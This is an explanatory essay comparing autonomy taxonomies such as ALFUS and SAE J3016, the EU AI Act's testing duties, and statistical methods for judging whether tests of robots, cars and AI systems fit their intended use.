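- **Mission complexity:** how demanding the task is.
- **Environmental complexity:** how difficult the surroundings are.
- **Human independence:** how far the system can do without people.

A robot vacuum in an empty room and a rescue robot in a collapsed building might score the same on human independence but very differently on the other two axes. According to NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), the working group first called its central concept "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability". The new name is clumsy but more accurate, because two of the three axes describe the context.

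Each axis has its own metrics, and a summary of their scores gives the level, on a scale such as 0 to 10. The steps between levels need not be equal, and a higher level need not include everything required at a lower one. A tester therefore can't treat the difference between two machines' levels as a distance between them, which is what a simple similarity score would do.

### SAE J3016: who drives and who takes over

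SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle industries, publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving under the number J3016. SAE International (2021) sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how they divide driving between a person and the system. The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events. It excludes decisions such as where to go. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as road type, weather and speed. The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or leaves that domain. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

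| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver, with limited help from the system | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to take over, in the vehicle or remote | Limited |
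| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | All road conditions that a typically skilled driver can manage |

A level applies to a feature, so one car may have a Level 2 feature for the motorway and a Level 4 feature for parking. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International considers it impossible in practice to specify a complete set of tests that would verify a level. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still classed as Level 3, and the user is still formally expected to be ready to take over. The level is therefore the manufacturer's claim about the feature, and testers still have to check whether the claim is true.

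The level numbers also don't rank features by difficulty. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International acknowledges that J3016 combines two independent things in a single list: the system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role. It therefore asks that any accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 include both the level and the operational design domain. For example, a valet parking system and a city taxi can both be Level 4 features.

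J3016 advises against the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers first used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but over time people began to use it for anything automated. The word also obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. Some people apply it only to Level 5 and others to every level, while some US state laws apply it from about Level 3 upwards. The advice hasn't been widely followed. SAE's own magazine was still called Autonomous Vehicle Engineering in 2022, when it reported that J3016 had rejected the word "from day one".

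SAE also discourages the term "unmanned", the central word in ALFUS, because it doesn't distinguish a car with a remote driver from a car that drives itself.

The April 2021 edition of J3016 still appears to be the latest. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the British standards catalogue lists as current but under review. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project to revise the ISO text, which began in August 2023.

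### How the white paper mixes the two up

In their white paper, Laplante and colleagues call for consistent definitions, but in the next sentence they define an autonomous vehicle almost word for word as ALFUS defines an unmanned system. They also credit the definition to the Department of Defense, although it comes from the NIST working group's publication.

Under the borrowed definition, a remote-controlled toy car is an autonomous vehicle because it has no operator aboard, but a self-driving car is not if its owner sits at the wheel, ready to take over. A tester who applied the white paper's rule literally could accept the toy as the same type of autonomous system as a driverless taxi.

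Laplante and colleagues also define semi-autonomous as "an unmanned system that is capable of autonomous operation between human interactions". This excludes a Level 3 car with its user aboard, because the car isn't unmanned, even though it seems to be the kind of system they have in mind.

They also write that J3016 has five levels. It has six, counting Level 0, which has no automation, so the error is minor. They cite the 2014 edition, which, according to ANSI's catalogue, gives detailed definitions for only the top three levels. The level numbers in their own ranking of proxies are unrelated to SAE's.

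### A vacuum, a car and a taxi on both scales

The table compares a robot vacuum, a car with a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, and a Level 4 taxi that carries passengers around a city centre without a driver. Its ratings from low to high are rough estimates, because a proper score would need the detailed ALFUS metrics.

| | Robot vacuum | Level 3 car, user in the driver's seat | Level 4 taxi |
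|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 level | None, since it is not a road vehicle | 3 | 4 |
| Unmanned system under ALFUS | Yes | Apparently not | Yes, if a passenger is not an operator |
| ALFUS mode | Fully autonomous, or semi-autonomous if it calls for help | None | Fully autonomous within its service area |
| Mission complexity | Low | Medium, if scored anyway | Medium to high |
| Environmental complexity | Low | Medium, if scored anyway | High |
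| Human independence | High | Medium, if scored anyway | High |

Only the taxi has a place on both scales. J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads open to the public, which rules out the vacuum.

The Level 3 car is harder to classify. ALFUS describes an operator as someone whose input the system expects at certain points in normal operation, and who diagnoses errors. The Level 3 user has a similar job and is aboard the car, but J3016 also allows the user to be remote. If the manufacturer moves that person to a control room, the feature remains at Level 3, while under ALFUS the car becomes a semi-autonomous unmanned system.

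Moving the user from the driver's seat to a control room matters for testing, even though the SAE level stays the same. A remote user can't feel a tyre burst and watches slightly delayed video, so a test with users in the car wouldn't show how well remote users do.

The taxi fits ALFUS only if its passenger doesn't count as an "operator", which is a reasonable reading. A passenger who books a ride through an app isn't operating the car, because the dispatch system gives the car its mission. A passenger who changes the destination on a screen during the ride comes closer to operating it. The ALFUS working group wrote for military and rescue robots, so it had little reason to decide whether such a passenger is an operator.

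The vacuum and the taxi both score high on human independence, but they differ on the other two axes, which matter most for obstacle avoidance. A tester who compared only human independence would miss these differences and call them a good match.

### What each level asks of a test

At Level 2 the driver has to notice the system's mistakes without being told. The system may fail to recognise a stationary lorry and give no warning, because it hasn't detected the error. A test of safety at this level has to include a driver who has been supervising long enough to get bored. Testing the software alone shows how often it makes mistakes, but not how many of them a driver would catch.

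At Level 3 the system has to recognise its own limits and ask for help in time. The ISO text, in a preview from iTeh Standards, expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Suppose a car at 110 km/h gives its user eight seconds. It travels about 244 metres in that time, with the system still steering, braking and avoiding other cars. The handover succeeds if

T_user ≤ T_available

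where T_user is the time the person needs to take over safely and T_available is the time for which the system can keep driving. A test has to measure both. T_available depends on the car, the road and the type of failure. T_user depends on the person and on what they were doing. Someone deep in a film will probably need longer than a test driver who knows that an alarm is coming. A test with alert professionals is therefore easier than real use, and a good result from it doesn't support a claim of reliability.

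If the maker requires that at least 99% of handovers succeed, about 300 representative handovers without a failure would give 95% confidence that the requirement is met. Ideally, 300 different people would perform them, because one volunteer who does all 300 will soon be very good at it, while most owners will do handovers too rarely to get much practice.

Some failures at Level 3 occur without a request for the user to take over. SAE International expects the user to notice an obvious fault in the vehicle, such as a broken suspension, and the ISO text gives the example of a burst tyre that makes the car handle badly. A fixed-base simulator, in which the driver's seat doesn't move, can test responses to an alarm but doesn't reproduce the jolt that is supposed to alert the user to the burst tyre.

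At Level 4 the taxi has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. A test should therefore make parts of it fail without anyone aboard intervening, and check whether it stops in a safe place. If the main power supply fails, for instance, the test has to show that the backup lasts long enough to get the taxi out of traffic.

The ISO text also mentions that an automated system may temporarily leave its operational design domain during the fallback. Suppose the maker designed the taxi for clear weather only, and fog comes down while it is in the middle lane. The taxi now has to cross a lane and park in fog. Tests done only within the operational design domain would never include this manoeuvre, so the maker also has to test a little beyond the domain's limits.

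Under J3016, a Level 4 feature is still Level 4 when a test driver supervises it, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. However, a test in which the driver takes over doesn't show what the taxi would have done alone. Suppose engineers cause 200 sensor failures, and the taxi stops safely in 188 cases while the safety driver steps in for the other 12. Without the driver, the success rate would have been between 94% (if all 12 had gone wrong) and 100% (if none had). It would be wrong to exclude the 12 and report 188 successes out of 188, since the driver probably stepped in when the situation looked worst.

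Level 5 removes the limits on the operational design domain, which makes the sampling problem much worse. The maker of a Level 4 car can list the streets of one city centre, but no test yard resembles all the roads covered by a Level 5 claim, which is that the car can drive on any road in its region that a typical driver could.

Tests on the vacuum could contribute very little at Level 3, where the test needs an urgent handover, but a bit more at Level 4. When its battery runs low, the vacuum stops cleaning and returns to its dock unaided, and J3016 counts an automatic return to the depot among the ways to reach a minimal risk condition. If the vacuum and the taxi shared the software that decides when to abandon a trip, tests on the vacuum might reveal a fault in that decision, but they wouldn't show whether the taxi can choose a safe place to stop, because the vacuum can stop safely almost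 anywhere on a living-room floor.

The word "stop" can mislead in the same way. In ALFUS, an emergency stop is an operator's command that cuts power to everything that moves. If a vacuum passes a test of this command, the result is not evidence that a taxi can decide to stop by itself and then steer to the roadside. Cutting the power could even make the taxi less safe, because some vehicles need power to brake or steer, as the working group noted.

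### Level numbers for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. J3016 does not cover agents that work entirely on a computer, and ALFUS covers them only if they control a physical machine. Researchers have therefore proposed new scales.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At Level 1 the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At Level 4 the agent involves the user only when it gets stuck or needs approval for an action. At Level 5 the user can only watch the agent and, if necessary, switch it off. Like SAE, the paper treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability.

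A Level 4 agent therefore still relies on a person at critical moments, whereas a Level 4 taxi must operate without one. In this respect, the agent is closer to a Level 3 car. A developer who reused the taxi's test plan for the agent because both were at "Level 4" might leave out the approver, and so never test whether a busy person reads a request before clicking "yes".

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) is closer to ALFUS. It describes agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. An agent that sorts one person's email and an agent that manages a company's payments might both run unattended, but they differ in efficacy, so a test of the first is poor evidence about the second.

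### Robustness: holding steady or doing little harm

Standards also define "robust" differently. ISO/IEC 25059:2023, an international quality model for AI systems, lists robustness as part of reliability and defines it as the degree to which a system can maintain its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances". ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024 is a guide to evaluating systems against that model. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (January 2023) uses a less demanding definition from another ISO document, which requires a robust system to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that such a system should limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

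Suppose mud covers the camera that a Level 3 car uses to find lane markings. The car detects the problem, prompts its user to take over, and uses radar and a map to stay in its lane until the user does. Under ISO/IEC 25059, the camera software has failed to maintain its correctness because it no longer finds any markings, but under NIST's addition the car has done well. Two testers could therefore watch the same event and disagree about whether the system is robust.

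These two requirements also need different proxies. To test whether the software maintains its correctness, a tester can smear increasing amounts of mud on a camera in a laboratory and count the errors, without involving the car, the road or the user. A test of whether the system limits harm must include the request, the remaining sensors and a person who has to respond, so a camera on a laboratory bench is not enough.

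"Any circumstances" is also impossible to test as written. A tester needs a list of conditions, and for a car the operational design domain provides a start, with rain, dusk, worn lane markings, and mud if the car will drive on farm roads. Even on those conditions, a system can maintain its level of performance while performing poorly. A camera that finds the lane in 78% of images in dry weather, rain and snow alike is steadier than one that finds it in 99%, 95% and 80% respectively, but it is worse in all three. A robustness requirement therefore needs both a minimum level of performance and a limit on how far performance may drop.

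The definitions can change between editions, so a requirement that relies on one should give the edition's year. ISO normally reviews technical specifications after three years, which would be 2027 for TS 25058. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for changes to NIST's framework, though on subjects other than robustness.

### One shared vocabulary or one for each field

The working group behind ALFUS wanted common definitions so that people who build different kinds of robots could understand each other. Standards for search-and-rescue robots, unmanned aircraft and undersea vehicles adopted or drew on its terms. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) argues that common terms also helped engineers working on automated cars learn from one another as the technology developed. Shared terms are especially useful for test proxies, because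 people in different fields can hardly reuse each other's tests without knowing what those tests covered.

Shared terms work less well outside the field that created them. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the J3016 levels. They found that specialised terms make communication more efficient, but the taxonomy often doesn't match what its audiences understand or need to know. They also concluded that it is hard to propose a clearly better taxonomy.

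General definitions have a drawback too, because they leave out what matters in a particular field. ALFUS gives two definitions of "obstacle". The general one covers anything that hinders a system's movement, including ditches and, in the working group's example, a hungry bear. The military one covers obstructions used to block an opposing force and cause it losses. Each makes sense in its context, but a car maker who searched an archive for old tests of "obstacle avoidance" might find ones with barriers and ditches and none with a child chasing a ball.

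ALFUS and SAE both compromised by combining general definitions with more specialised ones. ALFUS has a section of general terms and separate sections for defence and for search and rescue. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) compares J3016 to a constitution, under which other SAE groups write more detailed definitions that must be consistent with it. One of these, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), covers vehicles that exchange information with others and refers to J3016 for the meaning of the driving task.

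This arrangement is probably the best available for writing standards, but a tester choosing a proxy needs more detail than either layer provides. "Semi-autonomous" and "Level 3" are useful for finding candidates. The comparison itself should use plain descriptions that would rule out the vacuum, such as "a person who has been watching a film must take over within eight seconds at 110 km/h".

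## The EU rule that tests must fit the intended purpose, and how to calculate the fit

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to test them against measures and limits that suit the *intended purpose*, the use the maker says the system is meant for. This duty does not apply yet, and the articles that contain it don't include a method for telling whether a test suits a purpose. Statisticians and software testers have such methods, most of which need only simple arithmetic.

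### The testing duties in Articles 9 and 15

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III covers stand-alone systems for certain uses, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The *provider* puts the system on the market, and the *deployer* uses it.

Article 9 requires testing as part of risk management. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a provider must look for foreseeable risks in the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". The tests may include trials in real-world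 conditions.

"Prior defined" means a provider can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. "Probabilistic" means a system may fail at a stated rate, so the delivery robot's requirement of 99.9% has the right form. The last part is about which cases the test contains. Suppose a provider sells a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Portugal. High accuracy on the CVs of Irish software engineers would be poor evidence that the program ranks those applicants well, because the applicants, the language and the relevant skills are different.

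Article 15 adds that a system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act's preamble ties the appropriate level to the intended purpose and the state of the art, and calls on providers to declare the expected performance in the instructions for use (law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. A provider still has to decide how large a disruption the system must withstand, and ISO/IEC 25059 does not set a limit because it refers to "any circumstances".

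Because the provider states the intended purpose, it partly determines how hard the test is. A purpose of "ranking applicants for warehouse jobs in Portugal" needs fewer kinds of test case than "ranking job applicants". The duty to consider foreseeable misuse limits this somewhat. If employers will obviously use the warehouse program for office jobs too, the provider has to evaluate that risk, regardless of the program's instructions.

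### Later dates and late standards

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The original date for the stand-alone systems in Annex III was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring program in November 2027 and keep using it, and its provider would never have to meet the testing duties as long as the design stayed the same.

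The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes many robots, to a part of Annex I where the full high-risk rules don't apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, with a target date of 2 August 2028. If the delivery robot counts as machinery, its maker's testing duty will be in the machinery regulation.

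The Omnibus gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards were supposed to give providers the detail that the Act leaves out.

### The complaint that the draft set no quality level

The lack of detail had already drawn criticism in 2023, when the Act was still a draft. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) complained in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that the draft required a huge volume of documentation but did not define any level of testable quality. Petri Myllymäki, a Helsinki computer scientist whose review they printed with the paper, asked whether the drafts were "too vague".

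Nessler and colleagues imagine a knife whose intended purpose is cutting vegetables. Its makers developed it on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons, but it squashes crooked cucumbers and fails on one variety of apple. Nobody can draw a random sample from "cutting vegetables", so Nessler and colleagues would ask for the probability that the knife fails while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. A tester could estimate this probability by visiting randomly chosen households.

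Their remedy has three parts:

1. **A domain from which testers can draw cases.** The provider describes, in words, how someone could collect one random case at a time. For an X-ray system, this includes the type of machine, how patients stand and which patients it serves. Independent experts should understand the description in the same way.
2. **Minimum performance derived from the risks.** In ordinary risk analysis, engineers take the likelihood of a failure as given. Here they work out what likelihood would be acceptable, and the model has to meet it.
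3. **A test on independent random cases.** The tester draws them after training has finished, and neither the model nor its engineers may have learned anything about them beforehand.

The third part rules out a fixed official test set. If certification depended on one, information about it would eventually reach the people who train the models. Nessler and colleagues also consider rules about training data largely irrelevant. A perfectly balanced training set doesn't guarantee a fair model, so the tester has to check the finished model.

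Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, a certification company that was selling a certificate of this kind, so he had a commercial interest in the argument. However, the argument uses standard statistics.

The final Act only partly addresses the complaint. Article 9 requires a provider to set metrics and thresholds in advance, which is close to the second demand, but it doesn't include figures, a procedure for drawing test cases or any mention of random sampling. Leaving out the figures is reasonable, since no single failure rate could suit both a hiring program and a medical scanner. But every provider could be asked to write down a procedure for drawing cases. Standards could still require this, as could the guidelines the Commission must issue on Articles 8 to 15, but the standards were still overdue in July 2026, and the Act itself leaves the choice to the provider.

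Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling also measures only how often a system fails by accident. It gives little information about attacks, because an attacker searches for the rare input that makes the system fail. Chatbots have this problem even with well-meaning users, because they search too. A tester can sample typical first questions, but a user who dislikes the answer will rephrase the question until a better one appears.

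### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on a case drawn at random from real use. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is 1% for the Level 3 car's 300 handovers and 0.1% for the delivery robot's 3,000 encounters in the yard. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

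The bound assumes that the encounters are independent. Suppose the robot meets 30 actors 100 times each, for a total of 3,000 encounters. If success depends mostly on what a person is wearing, and each actor always wears the same coat, repeat encounters with the same actor add almost no information. The test then has closer to 30 independent cases than 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

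A maker can also spoil the calculation by testing several versions and reporting only the best result. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If the maker tests 20 versions with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, even with fresh cases each time. An honest report therefore has to include the failed attempts.

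Small groups need separate testing. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people. If wheelchair users are 1% of the people the robot meets, 3,000 random encounters will include about 30 of them. Even with no failures, the test shows only that the failure rate for wheelchair users is below about 10%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the maker needs 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users. Arranging these deliberately would be better than waiting for 300,000 random encounters.

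### The share of use that the test leaves out

The 3/n bound applies only to the conditions from which the tester drew the cases. Let u be the share of real use that is absent from the test. The tested part makes up the remaining 1 − u, with a failure rate of at most 3/n. Nothing is known about the absent part, so in the worst case the system always fails there:

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

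| Cases without a failure | u = 0 | u = 1% | u = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.99% | 5.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 5.10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

At u = 5%, no number of tests brings the bound below 5%. If snow lies on the pavement during 5% of the robot's encounters and the yard never has snow, the maker would gain almost nothing by increasing the yard tests from 3,000 encounters to 300,000, and far more from a week of tests in snow.

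u has to be well below the robot's target of 0.1%. If u is 0.05%, the maker needs about 6,000 encounters without a failure instead of 3,000.

The maker can estimate u by the same rule. It records the town's pavements with a camera on a trolley at the hours when the robot will work, then draws 6,000 encounters at random from the recordings. If all of them fall within the yard's conditions, u is at most about 0.05% with 95% confidence. Each of the two bounds could be wrong 5% of the time, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

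The worst case is often too pessimistic, since a robot that has never seen snow will probably still avoid most people in it. If the maker has evidence that the failure rate in snow is at most 10%, the snow adds 0.5% to the bound instead of 5%, which is still five times the robot's whole allowance. Alternatively, the maker can change the purpose by declaring that the robot works only on pavements free of snow and building it to stay in the depot otherwise. The 5% of use in snow is then no longer part of the intended use, and the test fits. If the instructions merely forbid snow but the robot still drives out in it, that counts as foreseeable misuse and the risk remains.

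### Counting the combinations that a test never shows

Often nobody knows how frequent each condition is, so a tester can only compare lists of conditions. Software testers have a measure for this called *t-way set difference combinatorial coverage*. Despite the word "coverage", it measures what is missing. Laplante and colleagues called for ways to measure the similarity between a proxy and its target in a white paper co-written by Rick Kuhn of NIST, who had already helped develop this measure. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines it.

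A *factor* is a condition, such as light, and its *values* are the forms it can take, such as day and night. A t-way combination fixes the values of t factors at once. If U is the set of t-way combinations that occur in use and T is the set that occurs in the test, then

gap = number of combinations in U but not in T ÷ number of combinations in U

A gap of 0 means the test includes every combination that occurs in use, and a gap of 1 means it includes none of them.

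The delivery robot's operating conditions include three factors: light (day or night), surface (dry or wet) and obstacle (static or moving). All eight combinations occur in use. The maker tests four of them: day-dry-static, day-dry-moving, day-wet-static and night-dry-static.

| | Number in use | Missing from the test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values (t = 1) | 6 | None | 0 |
| Pairs (t = 2) | 12 | Night and wet; night and moving; wet and moving | 3/12 |
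| Triples (t = 3) | 8 | Day-wet-moving; night-dry-moving; night-wet-static; night-wet-moving | 4/8 |

The maker could truthfully write that the robot had passed tests by day and night, on dry and wet ground, and with static and moving obstacles, even though it was never tested with a moving obstacle at night. A camera needs a longer exposure in the dark, and anything that moves during the exposure comes out blurred. Neither the night test nor the test with a moving obstacle would have shown this blur, because it occurs only when both conditions are present.

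The choice of tests matters as much as their number. Four other tests (day-dry-static, day-wet-moving, night-dry-moving and night-wet-static) contain all 12 pairs, so using them instead reduces the gap for pairs to 0 without adding tests. The gap for triples is still 4/8, because each test covers only one of the eight triples. In ordinary software, most faults involve the interaction of two, three or four factors, so tests that cover all pairs or triples catch a large share of them.

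The gap differs from u because it counts every combination equally, however rare. Suppose that 20% of encounters take place at night, 30% on wet ground and 40% with moving obstacles, independently of one another. The four triples missing from the maker's first plan then make up about 21% of real use. In a dry town where only 2% of encounters are at night, 2% on wet ground and 10% with moving obstacles, the same four triples make up about 0.4% of real use, yet the gap is 4/8 in both cases.

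### Does a gap predict errors?

Cody and colleagues tested the measure on a classifier that reads handwritten digits. They trained the classifier, a neural network, on 9,000 upright images, then rotated 10,000 images by 15 to 90 degrees and measured its accuracy at each angle. For every image they recorded four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop (0, 6, 8 or 9), how dark the image was, and which of 25 squares it fell in on a two-dimensional plot. To make the plot, they compressed the images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

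They calculated the gap for pairs in both directions, comparing the new images with the training images.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the training images that are absent from the rotated ones | Pairs in the rotated images that are absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
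| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The last column is the gap that a tester would naturally calculate, the share of the new setting that the model has never seen. It hardly follows accuracy. It is 7% at 15 degrees, where the network is nearly always right, and also at 75 degrees, where it is nearly always wrong. The gap in the opposite direction follows accuracy closely, possibly because rotated images fall into fewer regions of the map, so many old pairs disappear while few new ones appear. Seven angles, one network and one set of digits are too little evidence to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

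The missing pairs were more useful for identifying difficult images. Cody and colleagues divided the rotated images into those with only familiar pairs and those with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of the first group correctly and 18% of the second. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%. A tester with time to examine a few hundred images should therefore start with those that contain new pairs.

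However, the network can get an image wrong even when every pair in it appeared in training. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images were of this kind, and the network got 79% of them wrong.

In another experiment, they compared a network trained only on images at 15 degrees with one trained on images at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On new images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the gaps were almost the same, at 7.8% and 7.0%. But 1,337 of the 30,000 images had a pair unfamiliar to the first network, against 232 for the second, and overall accuracy works out at about 73% and 85%. Counting the images indicated the first network's lower accuracy more clearly than counting the pairs, for the same reason that u is more informative than the gap. The comparison slightly favours the second network, because it had more training images and had already been trained at 30 degrees, one of the test angles.

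In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) extended the work to six public datasets covering subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer, with 178 to 3,810 samples each. They trained three types of classifier on 80% of each dataset, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten random splits. Then they checked whether the gap to the training data differed between the cases a classifier got right and those it got wrong. It did in nearly every combination of dataset and classifier, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset.

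They also tried to improve the measure with metric learning, which transforms the data so that members of different classes lie further apart. Across six datasets and combinations of two, three and four factors, this increased the difference in 10 of 18 cases, left it unchanged in 5, and reduced it in all 3 cases for the rice dataset.

These results are weaker evidence about new settings than they may seem. A random split puts cases from the same source in both the training and test sets, as if the delivery robot's maker tested it in the same yard on another day. The metric learning used all the data, including the correct labels of the test cases, which a tester in a new setting wouldn't have. Cody and Freeman also calculated the share of training combinations that were absent from each group. A small group lacks more combinations because it has fewer cases, and a good classifier makes few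 errors, so the small size of the misclassified group may explain part of the difference.

Gaps may be more useful for choosing the next case than for predicting errors. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, used missing combinations to decide which cases people should label for training. Their best method came first in six trials, while an established method that picks the cases on which several classifiers disagree came first in seven.

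### A probability model as the requirement

Wiesbrock's report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) objects to combinatorial testing of AI systems because it ignores how often each case occurs. His example is a program that tells dogs from cats and recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both worked carefully, but neither figure is right for Germany, where he puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%.

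He therefore proposes writing the frequencies into the requirement. The customer and the engineers start with an *ontology*, a structured list of the things that can occur in the operational design domain, with their properties and relations. For an automatic train, the ontology includes types of track, curves, signals, weather and people near the rails. The customer and the engineers then divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind, and state how probable each class is. A requirement such as "90% accuracy on dogs and cats in Germany" then refers to a model that specifies how many dogs there are and how many of them are black. The developer and the tester can both draw cases from this model without seeing each other's cases.

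The probabilities have to include dependencies between properties. For example, thunderstorms bring lightning and wind together, and fewer people walk in the rain. Listing the probability of every combination soon becomes unmanageable, since ten properties with four classes each have more than a million combinations. Wiesbrock asks the modeller only for the frequency of each class by itself and a few simple functions for the dependencies, such as one that makes cold weather more likely in winter. An algorithm then calculates the remaining probabilities.

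For the delivery robot, the requirement might be 99.9% success on encounters drawn from a model in which, for example, 20% take place at night and half of those on wet ground. This would give Nessler and colleagues the domain they asked for, but they want cases from the real world. A draw from Wiesbrock's model produces only a description, such as "night, wet, moving pedestrian", which someone still has to stage or simulate.

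The model also allows a tester to work out when to stop. The simple rule of 3,000 encounters without a failure is harsh on good robots: one with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock uses a standard formula that limits both possible mistakes. Let p₀ be the highest permitted failure rate and p the rate that the maker expects. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a robot with rate p and a 5% risk of accepting one with rate p₀, the number of cases is

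n ≥ (1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

With p₀ at 0.1% and p at 0.05%, the test needs about 31,500 encounters, and the robot is allowed to fail up to about 22 of them. The maker must run ten times as many tests but gets a fair chance of passing.

Testers can still use old test results if they weight them. Both testers in the example could have got 90.7% by giving dogs a weight of 3/7 and cats a weight of 4/7. The weighted result can be less precise, however. The first tester photographed only 100 dogs, so the weighted result has a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, compared with less than ±2 for 1,000 animals in the right proportions. If a class has no test cases, its results can't be weighted, so its share of use goes into u.

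An average over the whole model can hide poor performance on one group. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that is allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. With equal numbers of each, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, even though the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. He would require the limit to hold for each group separately, and the model lets a tester draw cases for one group at a time.

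Wiesbrock writes that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none. This is a fair reason to stop ignoring frequencies, but a rough model can still produce the wrong verdict. Suppose the robot fails in 0.02% of encounters by day and 0.4% at night. If the model puts 20% of encounters at night, the overall rate is 0.096% and the robot passes. If the true share is 25%, the rate is 0.115% and the robot should have failed. Near the threshold, the maker has to know the share of night encounters to within about a percentage point.

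### Factors nobody listed

Coverage gaps, probability models, and indexes that rate how closely a harmless task resembles a dangerous one all depend on a list of factors, and none of them can reveal a factor missing from that list. In the experiment with rotated digits, the coverage gap had no relation to errors until Cody and colleagues added the autoencoder's map. The other three factors stay much the same when an image is rotated, so they barely distinguish an upside-down 7 from an upright one. Cody and colleagues knew that rotation was the problem because they had rotated the images themselves, but a maker who sends a robot into a new town doesn't know what has changed.

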